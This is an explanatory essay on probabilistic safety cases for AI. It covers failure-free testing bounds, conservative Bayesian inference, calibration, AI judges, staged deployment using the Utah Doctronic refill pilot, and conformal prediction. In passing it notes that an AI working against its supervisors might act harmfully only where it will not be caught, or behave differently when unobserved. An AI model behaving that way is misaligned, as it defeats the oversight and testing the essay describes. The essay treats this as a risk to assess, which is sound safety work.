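# Safety arguments for AI that rest on estimates rather than proof

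## What does it mean to expect that a system is safe?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and fields including the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety have since followed, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). AI developers have taken up the idea more recently, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, made them a research agenda in 2024. A few safety arguments end in a mathematical proof, but most end in a numerical estimate of how likely or how large a harm is, and a low estimate does not guarantee that the system is safe.

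### The parts of a safety case

Take an AI agent that handles 100,000 pharmacy refill requests a year. It checks the patient's record, asks some questions, and either sends the order to a pharmacy or passes the request to a physician. Suppose the agent is acceptable if it places at most one harmful order per 10,000 requests. An order is harmful if it injures the patient, for example because the dose is wrong or the drug interacts badly with another.

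*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. For the refill agent, the scope might be one version of the software, handling only renewals of non-controlled drugs in one state. The objective, which other writers call the top claim, is the limit of one in 10,000. The evidence is observable facts, such as test results, logs of past orders and pharmacists' opinions. The argument connects the evidence to the top claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines an argument as a rule that links what people know or assume to the claim they are investigating.

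The argument linking the evidence to the safety claim is the easiest part to leave out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. A reviewer can then check the test results but not why such tests bear on that risk. The developer is supposed to supply that reasoning, since reviewers presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Critics of safety cases say they often give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well they work, although most practitioners think they do.

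### Proof, bound and estimate

The last step of the argument, the one that reaches the top claim, can be a proof, a statistical bound or an estimate.

A proof shows that a harm cannot occur, given certain premises. An engineer could prove that no order for a controlled drug ever leaves the refill software, because a filter outside the AI model compares every order with a fixed list. The proof covers all inputs, including those nobody thought to test. But the harm must be defined mathematically, and "injures the patient" can't be. Whether a dose injures a patient depends on their kidney function, their other medicines and anything they forgot to mention.

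A statistical bound is an upper limit on how often harm occurs. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard example, in which 4,602 test cases without a failure support the claim, at 99% confidence, that a system fails less than once per 1,000 cases. The bound assumes that the testers noticed every failure and that each case was as likely to appear in the tests as in real use.

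An estimate is a best guess at how likely the harm is, and it may be too high or too low. It can come from a probabilistic model, a second AI system that predicts failures, or a panel of experts. People use estimates mostly when the harm is too rare to bound by testing. For example, Buhl and colleagues illustrate a safety objective with a probability below 10⁻⁷ a year of an event with 1,000 or more deaths, which would take tens of millions of years to check by watching a system. AISI's research agenda *Probabilistic Methods* adds a reason specific to AI: a system that works against its human supervisors might act harmfully only in the very rare cases where they will fail to catch it, and a small sample of its behaviour would miss those cases.

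These final steps can be wrong in different ways. A proof cannot be wrong about the harm it covers if its premises hold. A method that produces 99% bounds will be wrong up to one time in a hundred even when its assumptions hold, and its users know this in advance. An estimate has no known error rate unless someone has checked how earlier estimates from the same source turned out. Real safety cases combine all of these. Buhl and colleagues list formal proofs, tests and expert judgement as kinds of evidence, and remark that certainty about a claim is rare.

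### The failure rate and the confidence in it

Bounds and estimates both involve probabilities, and readers easily confuse two uses of the word.

The failure rate is the probability that the system fails harmfully on one task from its operational distribution, the mix of inputs and situations in real use. Bishop and colleagues report that computer scientists came to accept failure rates for software because nobody knows beforehand which inputs cause failure or when those inputs will arrive. Some had earlier held that such a rate was meaningless, because a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time.

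The failure rate therefore depends on the users as well as the software. Suppose the refill agent makes a harmful error on one in 50 requests from patients with kidney disease and on no others. If those patients send 0.5% of the requests, the failure rate is 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001, which is the limit. At a clinic where they send 5% of the requests, the same software would have a failure rate ten times the limit.

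The rate also does not determine the number of harmful orders in a given year. An agent exactly at the limit places an average of ten a year, but if its failures are independent, it will place more than ten in about four years out of ten.

Confidence is a reasoner's probability that a claim is true. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement. "The agent's failure rate is at most one in 10,000" is therefore a claim. A reviewer's 95% confidence in it reflects the evidence, so more testing could raise that figure to 99% without making the agent any less dangerous. Engineers call the chance in the failure rate aleatory uncertainty and the doubt about the claim epistemic uncertainty. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which describes a method for building safety cases, shows how to write the confidence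 into the top claim, which makes it harder to quote the failure rate or the confidence without the other.

Regulators can approve a system without settling how confident they must be in its estimated failure rate, as they did in the early 1990s when licensing Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The original requirement was that the reactor's protection software fail at most once per 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence, so reviewers re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that one failure per 1,000 demands would be acceptable. The regulators accepted the system on that basis. Bishop and colleagues observe that it was unclear how confident the assessor was in the new figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be. Extensive testing after licensing supported the new figure with high confidence, but the regulators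 did not have that result when they made their decision.

For a decision about the next order, rate and confidence merge into one number. Write p for the unknown failure rate. The probability that the next order is harmful is then the average of p over everything the reasoner thinks possible, each value weighted by its probability, which statisticians write E(p). Imagine a reviewer who is 99% confident that the refill agent's rate is one in 100,000, ten times better than necessary, and who gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that it is one in 100. Then

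E(p) = 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011.

The expected rate is above the limit, although the reviewer is 99% sure that the agent meets the limit. Almost all the expected harm comes from the unlikely case, in which the agent would place about 1,000 harmful orders a year.

How bad can this get? Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, work out the worst case for an expert who will say only that the rate is below y with probability 1 − x. The leftover doubt x might belong to a system that fails every time, and the rest of the probability might sit right at y, so the chance of failure on the next task can be as high as

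(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

With 99% confidence in the refill agent's limit, x is 0.01 and y is 0.0001, so the result is just over 1%, a hundred times the limit. This is harsh because it assumes that the agent harms every patient if the limit is wrong, which hardly anyone who doubts the agent believes. A milder form of the effect appeared when Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety function. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it failed less than once per 100 demands, yet their expected rate was one in 100.

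### Calibration and sharpness

An estimate deserves trust if its source has a good record, and the usual test of a record is calibration. An estimator is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, the event happens in a fraction p:

P(event | forecast = p) = p, for every p that the estimator uses.

To measure the departure from this ideal, Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating: Beating Forecasters at Their Own Game*, use the calibration score

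K = (1/n) Σ (cₛ − a(cₛ))².

Here n is the number of cases, cₛ is the forecast in case s, and a(cₛ) is the fraction of cases with forecast cₛ in which the event happened. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe, meaning they break their limits, and a forecaster gives each system a 1% chance of being unsafe. Every forecast is the same and 1% of the systems are unsafe, so K = (0.01 − 0.01)² = 0. A regulator who approves any system with a forecast below 2% will approve all 1,000, including the 10 unsafe ones.

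Dawid makes the same point about weather in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), noting that a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is well calibrated. In a sense the regulator got what the threshold was meant to ensure, since fewer than 2% of approved systems were supposed to be unsafe and only 1% are. But 1% of the pool was unsafe before anyone made a forecast, so a regulator who approved every system without reading anything would have done as well.

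Besides calibration, a forecaster needs sharpness, the ability to tell cases apart. All three forecasters in this table are perfectly calibrated on the same 1,000 systems.

| Forecasts | Mean squared error | Approvals below 2% | Unsafe approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for all 1,000 (10 unsafe) | 0.0099 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 4% for 200 (8 unsafe); 0.25% for 800 (2 unsafe) | 0.0097 | 800 | 2 |
| 50% for 20 (10 unsafe); 0% for 980 (none unsafe) | 0.0050 | 980 | 0 |

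The middle forecaster cuts unsafe approvals from ten to two but also rejects 192 safe systems. The mean squared error, a common measure of accuracy, barely changes. When a harm is rare, an overall accuracy score is a poor guide to whether an estimator catches it.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend that forecasters maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration is needed because sharpness, in their strict sense, depends only on the forecasts. A forecaster who gives 0% to all 1,000 systems is as sharp as possible but wrong about ten of them. Once forecasts are calibrated, greater sharpness is equivalent to smaller error, as *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) shows.

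Even with plenty of data, a calibration check can fail to separate good forecasters from poor ones. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each scattered around a value that represented the current state of the atmosphere. One forecaster knew that value every time and issued exactly the right probability distribution. Another ignored it and always issued the same broad distribution, the long-run climate. Two more made deliberate errors. The standard check is to find where each outcome falls within its forecast distribution and test whether those positions are evenly spread. The positions were evenly spread, or nearly so, for all four forecasters, and the charts looked alike.

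A forecaster's confidence in their own calibration is not evidence that they are well calibrated. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. When each outcome is known before the next forecast, this holds however poor the forecaster's record so far. The evidence has to come from comparing many forecasts with their outcomes. Checking a forecast of 1% takes hundreds of comparable systems whose safety has since been established, and a regulator of advanced AI would probably struggle to find that many.

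### From the prediction to the patients

The refill agent has a real counterpart in Utah, where a pilot that began in January 2026 uses an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. Under the state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy, and from then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The benchmarks include the share of requests the AI approves, how often it agrees with physicians and, later, patient satisfaction. The company must report any adverse health outcomes it learns of, but none of the benchmarks measures them.

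Over the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In 97% of cases, at least one of two reviewers found the renewal appropriate. The remaining 3% is 300 times the refill agent's limit of one in 10,000, but it is not a rate of harm, because reviewers who withheld approval were asking for more information. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Physicians could also have agreed with harmful renewals, because they judged each one on the information the AI had gathered. If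 the AI never asked about a second medicine, the physician might not have learned of it.

These figures also describe an AI with a physician overseeing every order. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, while 11 members of the state's medical licensing board had called for a halt. The state concluded in its review that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. Outside testers had found weaknesses under adversarial use, and how much these matter depends on how many users are not typical.

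Five gaps can open between a prediction that the refill agent is safe and the safety of its patients:

- One system is not a class of systems, and a forecast that is right on average over 1,000 agents leaves open whether this agent is among the ten unsafe ones.
- Tests are not deployment, because real patients may send a different mix of requests and the agent may behave differently when nobody is checking.
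- Evaluators usually measure a proxy for harm, such as disagreement with a physician, because the injuries themselves are rare and may take months to appear.
- Developers release the systems that score best, and a top score may owe as much to the estimator's errors as to the system's safety.
- The argument itself may rest on a false assumption or a faulty step, and the probability at the end of it seldom includes the chance of that.

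## How much can failure-free testing show?

Suppose for now that none of these gaps exists. The refill agent's developers draw test requests at random from those it will receive in use, pharmacists recognise every harmful order, and nobody changes the software. The agent then handles n requests without placing a harmful order. This is the best result a test can give, and engineers know fairly precisely how strong a safety claim it supports.

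### The 3/n bound

If the failure rate is p and failures are independent, the agent handles one request safely with probability 1 − p and all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The refill agent therefore needs about 30,000 failure-free tests to support its limit of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, and about 46,000 for 99%.

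The best-known use of this calculation concerns self-driving cars. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the US research institute RAND, asked how far such cars must drive to show that they cause fatal accidents no more often than human drivers, who cause about one per 100 million miles. They found that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. Strigini (2021) calculates that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. The difficulty was already familiar from aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discussed a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. By the 3/n bound, showing that a system meets this requirement would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*,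 the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The 95% confidence level means that an agent whose failure rate exceeds the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The chance that an agent which passed exceeds the limit may be much higher. Suppose 990 of 1,000 agents have a failure rate just above the limit and the other ten never fail. About 50 of the 990 will pass by luck, along with the ten that never fail, so about five out of six agents that pass will be over the limit.

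Even an agent with a tenth of the permitted failure rate has a 26% chance of failing the test by placing at least one harmful order in 30,000 requests. Developers can decide in advance to allow one failure, but the test then requires about 47,000 requests.

### What the tester believed beforehand

A Bayesian reasoner can calculate the probability that the agent meets its limit, but must start from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. The uniform prior, a common choice, treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability that the rate is at most p is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹. The Bayesian needs one test fewer than the classical statistician to reach 95%, but the classical 95% is a confidence level, not the probability that the agent meets its limit.

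The same prior also yields a forecast. The probability that m more requests will go well, after n that did, is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this is almost exactly one half. Littlewood and Strigini similarly showed that a system that has run for some period without failure has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the refill agent would have a 23% chance of handling its first 100,000 requests without a harmful order. The agent might still be acceptable, since the expected number of harmful orders in that year is about three and the limit is ten.

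A uniform prior is an odd choice for a medical product, because it gives a 99.99% probability, before any testing, that the agent breaks its limit. Littlewood and Strigini admitted that their own version was unrealistic and tried more sensible ones. In their examples, an observer who gave a system a 50% chance of surviving a million hours after seeing 1,000 clean ones must have given it at least a 46% chance before the test. The 1,000 hours added almost nothing, so anyone who is very confident after a modest test must have been nearly as confident before it.

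### Conservative Bayesian inference

When testing finds no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and hardly anyone can defend a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only the part that the assessor can defend.

The assessor chooses a goal ε that is stricter than the limit p, and states a confidence θ that the system meets that goal. For the refill agent, they might be 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, so the assessor looks for the one that leaves the least confidence that the system meets the limit after n tests without a failure.

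The 90% has to lie somewhere between zero and ε. A clean run is least likely at ε itself, so the assessor places all of the 90% there. The other 10% has to lie above ε. Any part of it between ε and p would count in the agent's favour, and an agent far above p would probably fail the test and be found out. The assessor therefore places the whole 10% just above p, where the agent breaks its limit but is as hard as possible to catch. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior confidence:

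C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, proved that no prior consistent with the stated beliefs gives a lower figure, and extended the method to tests with a few failures. Setting C to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean tests for 95% confidence in the limit |
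|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 70% | 23,300 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 57,100 |

An assessor whose prior confidence is below about 56% needs more tests than the 3/n bound requires. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that 90% prior confidence in the goal of a car 100 times safer than a human driver cuts RAND's figure of 275 million miles to 69 million, while 10% prior confidence raises it to 476 million. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than that goal, because the assessor's stated beliefs give no reason to expect a safer car.

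Which prior is conservative depends on the quantity being estimated. The prior above is the worst case for confidence in the limit, but the worst case for the expected failure rate is still the agent that harms every patient. Before any testing, that worst case gives an expected rate of about 10%, whereas an assessor who reused the earlier prior would get about two in 100,000. Zhao and colleagues warn that such reuse always errs towards optimism.

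Even a short test greatly lowers the expected failure rate, because an agent that fails constantly would fail during it. With 90% prior confidence that the goal is met, 100 failure-free tests reduce the worst-case expected rate from 10% to about four in 10,000, and 8,300 reduce it to about 1.5 in 100,000. Strigini (2025) notes that operation without surprises steadily reduces the risk from doubts like the remaining 10%.

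### Where could the prior confidence come from?

The refill agent's developers save more than 20,000 tests by being 90% confident beforehand, so a reviewer should ask why they were so confident. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at earlier systems that passed the same checks and starting from the fraction that turned out to be good enough after long use. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the case where a development method has succeeded n times out of n. If the observer began with no view of how often the method succeeds, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes out of eight.

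But someone must first show that each of the eight agents fails at most once per 100,000 requests, which takes about 300,000 requests without a failure for each agent. The ninth agent must also resemble the others. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between software products, and it would be hard to argue that an agent built on a newly trained language model is similar enough to its predecessors.

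Car makers also gain confidence from safety monitors that involve no machine learning, such as a unit that brings the car to a stop. Engineers can verify these by conventional methods. The refill agent could have a simple program that rejects doses outside a fixed range and drugs on a list of dangerous combinations. That would justify high confidence about those errors, but not about others, such as failing to ask about a second medicine. Zhao, Robu and colleagues note that a monitor's success rate also depends on the situations the learned part creates, so a figure measured with one model may not hold for the next.

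The rest is expert judgement. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes formal methods for eliciting it, in which experts study the evidence and say how surprised they would be by various outcomes. These methods let others inspect a judgement, but they don't produce a single correct number, so the assessor should repeat the calculation for every defensible value. If those values range from 70% to 90%, the refill agent needs 23,300 tests rather than 8,300.

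Experts have been badly wrong about expensively verified software. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites early Space Shuttle software, which had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. For a learned system with no comparable predecessors, probably no one can defend 90% confidence in a failure rate below one in 100,000, and the developers would do better to plan for at least 30,000 tests.

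### Tests that succeed or fail together

All these figures rest on the assumption that the tests are independent. Suppose the 30,000 test requests are really 1,000 patient histories, each worded 30 ways, and the agent gets all 30 versions of a history right or all 30 wrong. The developers have then run only 1,000 independent tests, and their bound is 3/1,000, thirty times the limit.

Suspecting that test results are correlated can also greatly reduce an assessor's confidence. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) added one quantity to the model, the probability that a failure is followed by another. When it is higher than the ordinary failure rate, failures come in bursts. They considered an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once per 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails at most once per 10,000. If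 the assessor gives bursts even a small prior probability, the worst-case confidence first rises as failure-free tests accumulate, then falls towards zero.

A very long run of passes starts to look like a sign that something is wrong with the tests. They may all be easy, for instance, or the procedure that checks the answers may be missing failures. In the extreme case, every outcome repeats the first, so a system with failure rate p has a probability of 1 − p of passing any number of tests. A system with independent failures and a lower failure rate ε passes n tests with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The first system is therefore more likely to produce a long enough clean run, even though its failure rate is higher.

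Even a small doubt about whether test outcomes are independent can greatly weaken the claim they support. After 100,000 tests without a failure, an assessor who is certain of independence can claim with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 4.7 in 100,000. If the same assessor gives positive correlation a prior probability of 0.35%, the bound rises to one in ten. This is a worst case, and evidence about how the developers chose the tests can rule out much of it. The assessor can also remain confident if the software might contain no faults at all, but nobody could say that of a language model. A few isolated failures can even help, because they show that the outcomes are not all copies of the first.

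### Failures in the record

Most real tests of AI systems turn up some failures, and even one failure greatly increases the number of tests needed. With 90% prior confidence, the refill agent needs 8,300 tests without a failure. If one of its test orders is harmful, the total rises to about 54,000, provided the assessor can rule out failure rates below one in a million. If the assessor can rule out only rates below 10⁻¹⁵, the total rises to about 261,000. The increase arises because a sceptic may believe that an agent that met its goal would hardly ever fail, so a single failure would be strong evidence that it did not meet the goal.

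In August 2026 Salako and Muhammad showed that the result can also depend on how much detail the log contains. They considered a car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening when it should not, or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. One assessor knows which kind of failure occurred, and another knows only that there was a failure. Both need the same number of tests as long as the log contains no failures.

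After one failure, the assessor who doesn't know what type of failure it was can regain 95% confidence through a finite run of further successes. The assessor who knows the type may never regain it. If their prior evidence sets a lower bound only on the total failure rate, a good monitor might never fail in this way, in which case the failure proves that this monitor isn't good. Recovery is possible if the evidence sets a lower bound for each type of failure, but it can take 1,000 times as many successes as an assessor would calculate from the less detailed log. Using that log therefore gives a more optimistic answer, even with a method designed to be conservative. An assessor who has only the less detailed log can stay safe by calculating the confidence for every possible mix of failure types and using the lowest.

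The study assumes that the log labels each outcome correctly. Developers who test an agent on tens of thousands of requests will probably use a second AI model to do the labelling, and it will make mistakes. Let r be the true rate of harmful orders, d the fraction of them that the judge detects, and a the fraction of harmless orders that it flags by mistake. The fraction it flags overall is

f = dr + a(1 − r), so r = (f − a)/(d − a).

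Suppose the judge flags 0.3% of the refill agent's orders overall, and that it flags 80% of harmful orders and 0.2% of harmless ones. Then the estimated share of orders that are harmful is r = (0.003 − 0.002)/(0.8 − 0.002) ≈ 0.125%. This is less than half the flagged rate but about 12.5 times the limit. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

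The estimate is only as accurate as the two error rates used to calculate it. If the judge's false-alarm rate were really 0.25%, the estimate would fall by half, to about 0.06%, and at 0.3% it would be zero. Such a judge is nearly useless by itself for an agent close to its limit. In 30,000 orders, the judge would raise about 60 false alarms, give or take eight by chance, while an agent exactly at the limit would add only two or three true detections.

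Pharmacists can deal with the false alarms by checking every flagged order, about 90 in this example. The misses are harder to deal with because they are among the 29,910 orders that nobody checks. If the pharmacists confirm that every flag was a false alarm, the run has no known failures. But if the judge detects only 80% of failures, it takes about 37,400 orders with no known failures to support the limit, compared with 30,000 for a perfect judge.

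The 80% is an estimate too, usually from orders that someone already knows to be harmful. If the judge catches 40 out of 50, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. The judge may also do worse on the agent's real mistakes than on planted ones. Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs because an input on which one program fails is probably difficult, which makes the other more likely to fail on it too. An agent and its judge could fail on the same orders for the same reason, especially if they are built on similar models.

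### When the software changes

Developers update AI systems often, and a record of failure-free tests applies directly only to the version tested. Suppose the refill agent has passed its 8,300 tests, and the developers then release a new version that they believe is no worse. Zhao and colleagues derived a conservative formula for how many new tests that version needs. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, no new tests are needed, because the old ones count in full. By the formula, an assessor who is 99% sure needs about 2,400 new tests, and one who is 80% sure needs about 21,900.

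The last figure is higher than the 8,300 that the old version originally needed. The assessor had 90% prior confidence in the old version's failure rate, but knows only that the new version is probably no worse. Beyond a certain point, more failure-free tests of the old version make the case for the new one harder. They increasingly support the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect, and the new one could easily be worse than that.

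Old evidence is also worth less when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) models a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident in a low failure rate in each season. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones. When the car had already completed 200 summer scenarios without failure, the winter record raised confidence that it met its target from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving would have added little.

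### Confidence from staged deployment

If testing can't provide enough evidence, the rest has to come from real use. Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that only deployment at scale can resolve the uncertainty about a car's safety, but the same uncertainty is a reason not to deploy it. Developers usually respond by starting with a small deployment and expanding it as long as nothing goes wrong.

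Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out how fast such an expansion can go. They ask for the probability of no accident over a limited future period, which is easier to support than a very low failure rate. Let P be the prior probability that the system's failure rate is zero, or low enough to ignore over that period. After s uses without an accident, the probability of t more is at least the lowest value, over all failure rates q, of

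[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ˢ⁺ᵗ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ˢ].

The result depends on P and on the ratio of t to s. With P at 90%, a record without failures supports about 95% confidence that a future period three times as long will also have none. If that period passes without failure, the next can be longer still.

For example, Utah's pilot has stages of 250 and then 1,000 patients. Suppose each patient makes one request and the first 250 are all harmless. A reviewer who wants 95% confidence that the next 1,000 will be harmless must have been about 91% confident at the start that the failure rate was negligible. Without the first stage, the reviewer would have needed to be 95% confident, so 250 harmless requests lower the prior confidence needed by only four percentage points.

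Expansion also shortens the time that a clean record covers. In the paper's example, a clean record supports five times as much future driving, so a fleet of constant size that has run for one year without an accident can run for another five. If the fleet grows at a steady rate, it does that much driving in only about a year and a half. Software can spread much faster than cars. At 100,000 requests a year, the refill agent would handle its next 1,000 in less than four days, and a developer could switch it on at many more clinics overnight.

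The method assumes that neither the system nor its use changes between stages, and it gives no confidence after a single accident. It therefore suits an early rollout better than long service. Even an acceptable refill agent will eventually place a harmful order, since its limit allows an average of ten a year. A few years at that rate would produce enough harmful orders to estimate the failure rate directly, if somebody traced the injuries to the agent.

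## What do conformal guarantees cover?

A failure rate describes the refill agent's orders as a whole, but the physicians who oversee the agent want to know which orders to check. Most AI models can attach a confidence score to each answer, but usually nobody knows whether those scores are calibrated. Conformal prediction turns the scores, however poor, into sets of answers that contain the right one with a guaranteed frequency. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s. It appeals to people who write safety arguments because it assumes nothing about the model and its guarantee holds for a finite amount of data.

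### Split conformal prediction

Suppose patients describe their medicine in their own words, such as "the small white blood pressure pill", and a model gives every drug in the pharmacy's catalogue a probability of being the one they mean. The developers want a shortlist that contains the right drug at least 90% of the time, so the permitted error rate α is 0.1. They set aside n = 1,000 past requests for which they know the right drug and on which they did not train the model. Split conformal prediction, the most common version, then has three steps:

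1. Score each of these calibration cases by how badly the model did on it, for example one minus the probability it gave to the right drug.
2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up, so k is 901 here.
3. For a new request, put every drug whose score is at or below the threshold on the shortlist.

If the 901st smallest score is 0.85, the shortlist contains every drug with a probability of at least 15%. The agent can go ahead when there is only one such drug and ask the patient when there are several.

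The guarantee needs the 1,000 calibration cases and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that their joint probability is the same in whatever order they come. Imagine sorting all 1,001 scores, including the new request's score for its right drug. Since no case is special, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,001 positions (ties can only help). The right drug makes the shortlist if its score is among the 901 lowest, and the probability of that is

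k/(n + 1) = 901/1,001 ≈ 90.01%.

This argument holds however good or bad the model is. A poor model gets high scores on the calibration cases, which raises the threshold and lengthens the shortlists. A model that assigned its probabilities at random would still reach 90% coverage, with shortlists containing about 90% of the catalogue. Coverage alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is good, and a reviewer should also check the length of the shortlists.

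The developers have to keep the calibration cases out of training, because a model does better on cases it has seen, which would make the threshold too low. An alternative called full conformal prediction uses all the data for both training and calibration, but it refits the model for every candidate answer to every new question. In *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) made this practical for 1,000 image categories by first ruling out the unlikely ones and then refitting only a simple final layer.

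### Three meanings of 90% coverage

The 90% is an average over both the new request and the calibration set, and statisticians call it marginal coverage. If many developers each drew their own 1,000 calibration cases and then served one patient, the shortlist would contain the right drug for about 90% of those patients.

In practice, a developer draws one calibration set and uses its threshold for every patient. That threshold has a fixed coverage, which may be above or below 90%. If the scores are independent and have no ties, coverage varies across calibration sets according to a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, where n is the number of calibration cases and the threshold is the kth smallest score. The standard deviation of coverage is about 0.9 percentage points with 1,000 calibration cases and about 3 points with 100. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu warn that someone who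 asks for 90% may get closer to 85%. With 100 cases, about one calibration set in 18 gives coverage below 85%.

A developer can guard against low coverage in a particular predictor by choosing a stricter threshold. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes guarantees for the single predictor an engineer will use, rather than for the average one. For 95% confidence of at least 90% coverage, a developer with 100 calibration cases needs to use the 96th smallest score rather than the 91st, as calculated from the Beta distribution.

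Even a threshold with exactly 90% coverage can fail a particular group of patients. If coverage is 99% for nine tenths of patients and 9% for the rest, the average is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 90%.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, if those for older patients were accurate enough to make up the difference. A young patient would then have little reason to be reassured by the overall rate.

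Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, restated by Barber and colleagues, proved that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for each patient without further assumptions. When features such as weight and blood results vary continuously, no calibration case matches a new patient exactly, so the data can't rule out that patients exactly like this one respond in some entirely different way. A method that has to be right whatever the truth is would need to include nearly every possible outcome, and the proof shows that its prediction intervals would have infinite average length.

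Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to ask for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if the 0.5% of errors all fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. They proved that no method does substantially better, so protecting every possible group of that size requires very wide intervals.

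Protecting a few groups chosen in advance is much easier. The developers can calibrate separately for patients with kidney disease and for everyone else, which gives each group its own 90% guarantee. But each group then needs its own calibration cases. If patients with kidney disease send 0.5% of requests, a sample of 1,000 requests contains about five from them, and a 90% guarantee requires at least nine. Collecting 100 would take a sample of about 20,000. Any group the developers didn't think of beforehand has only the guarantee that holds on average across all requests.

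### The price of small risks

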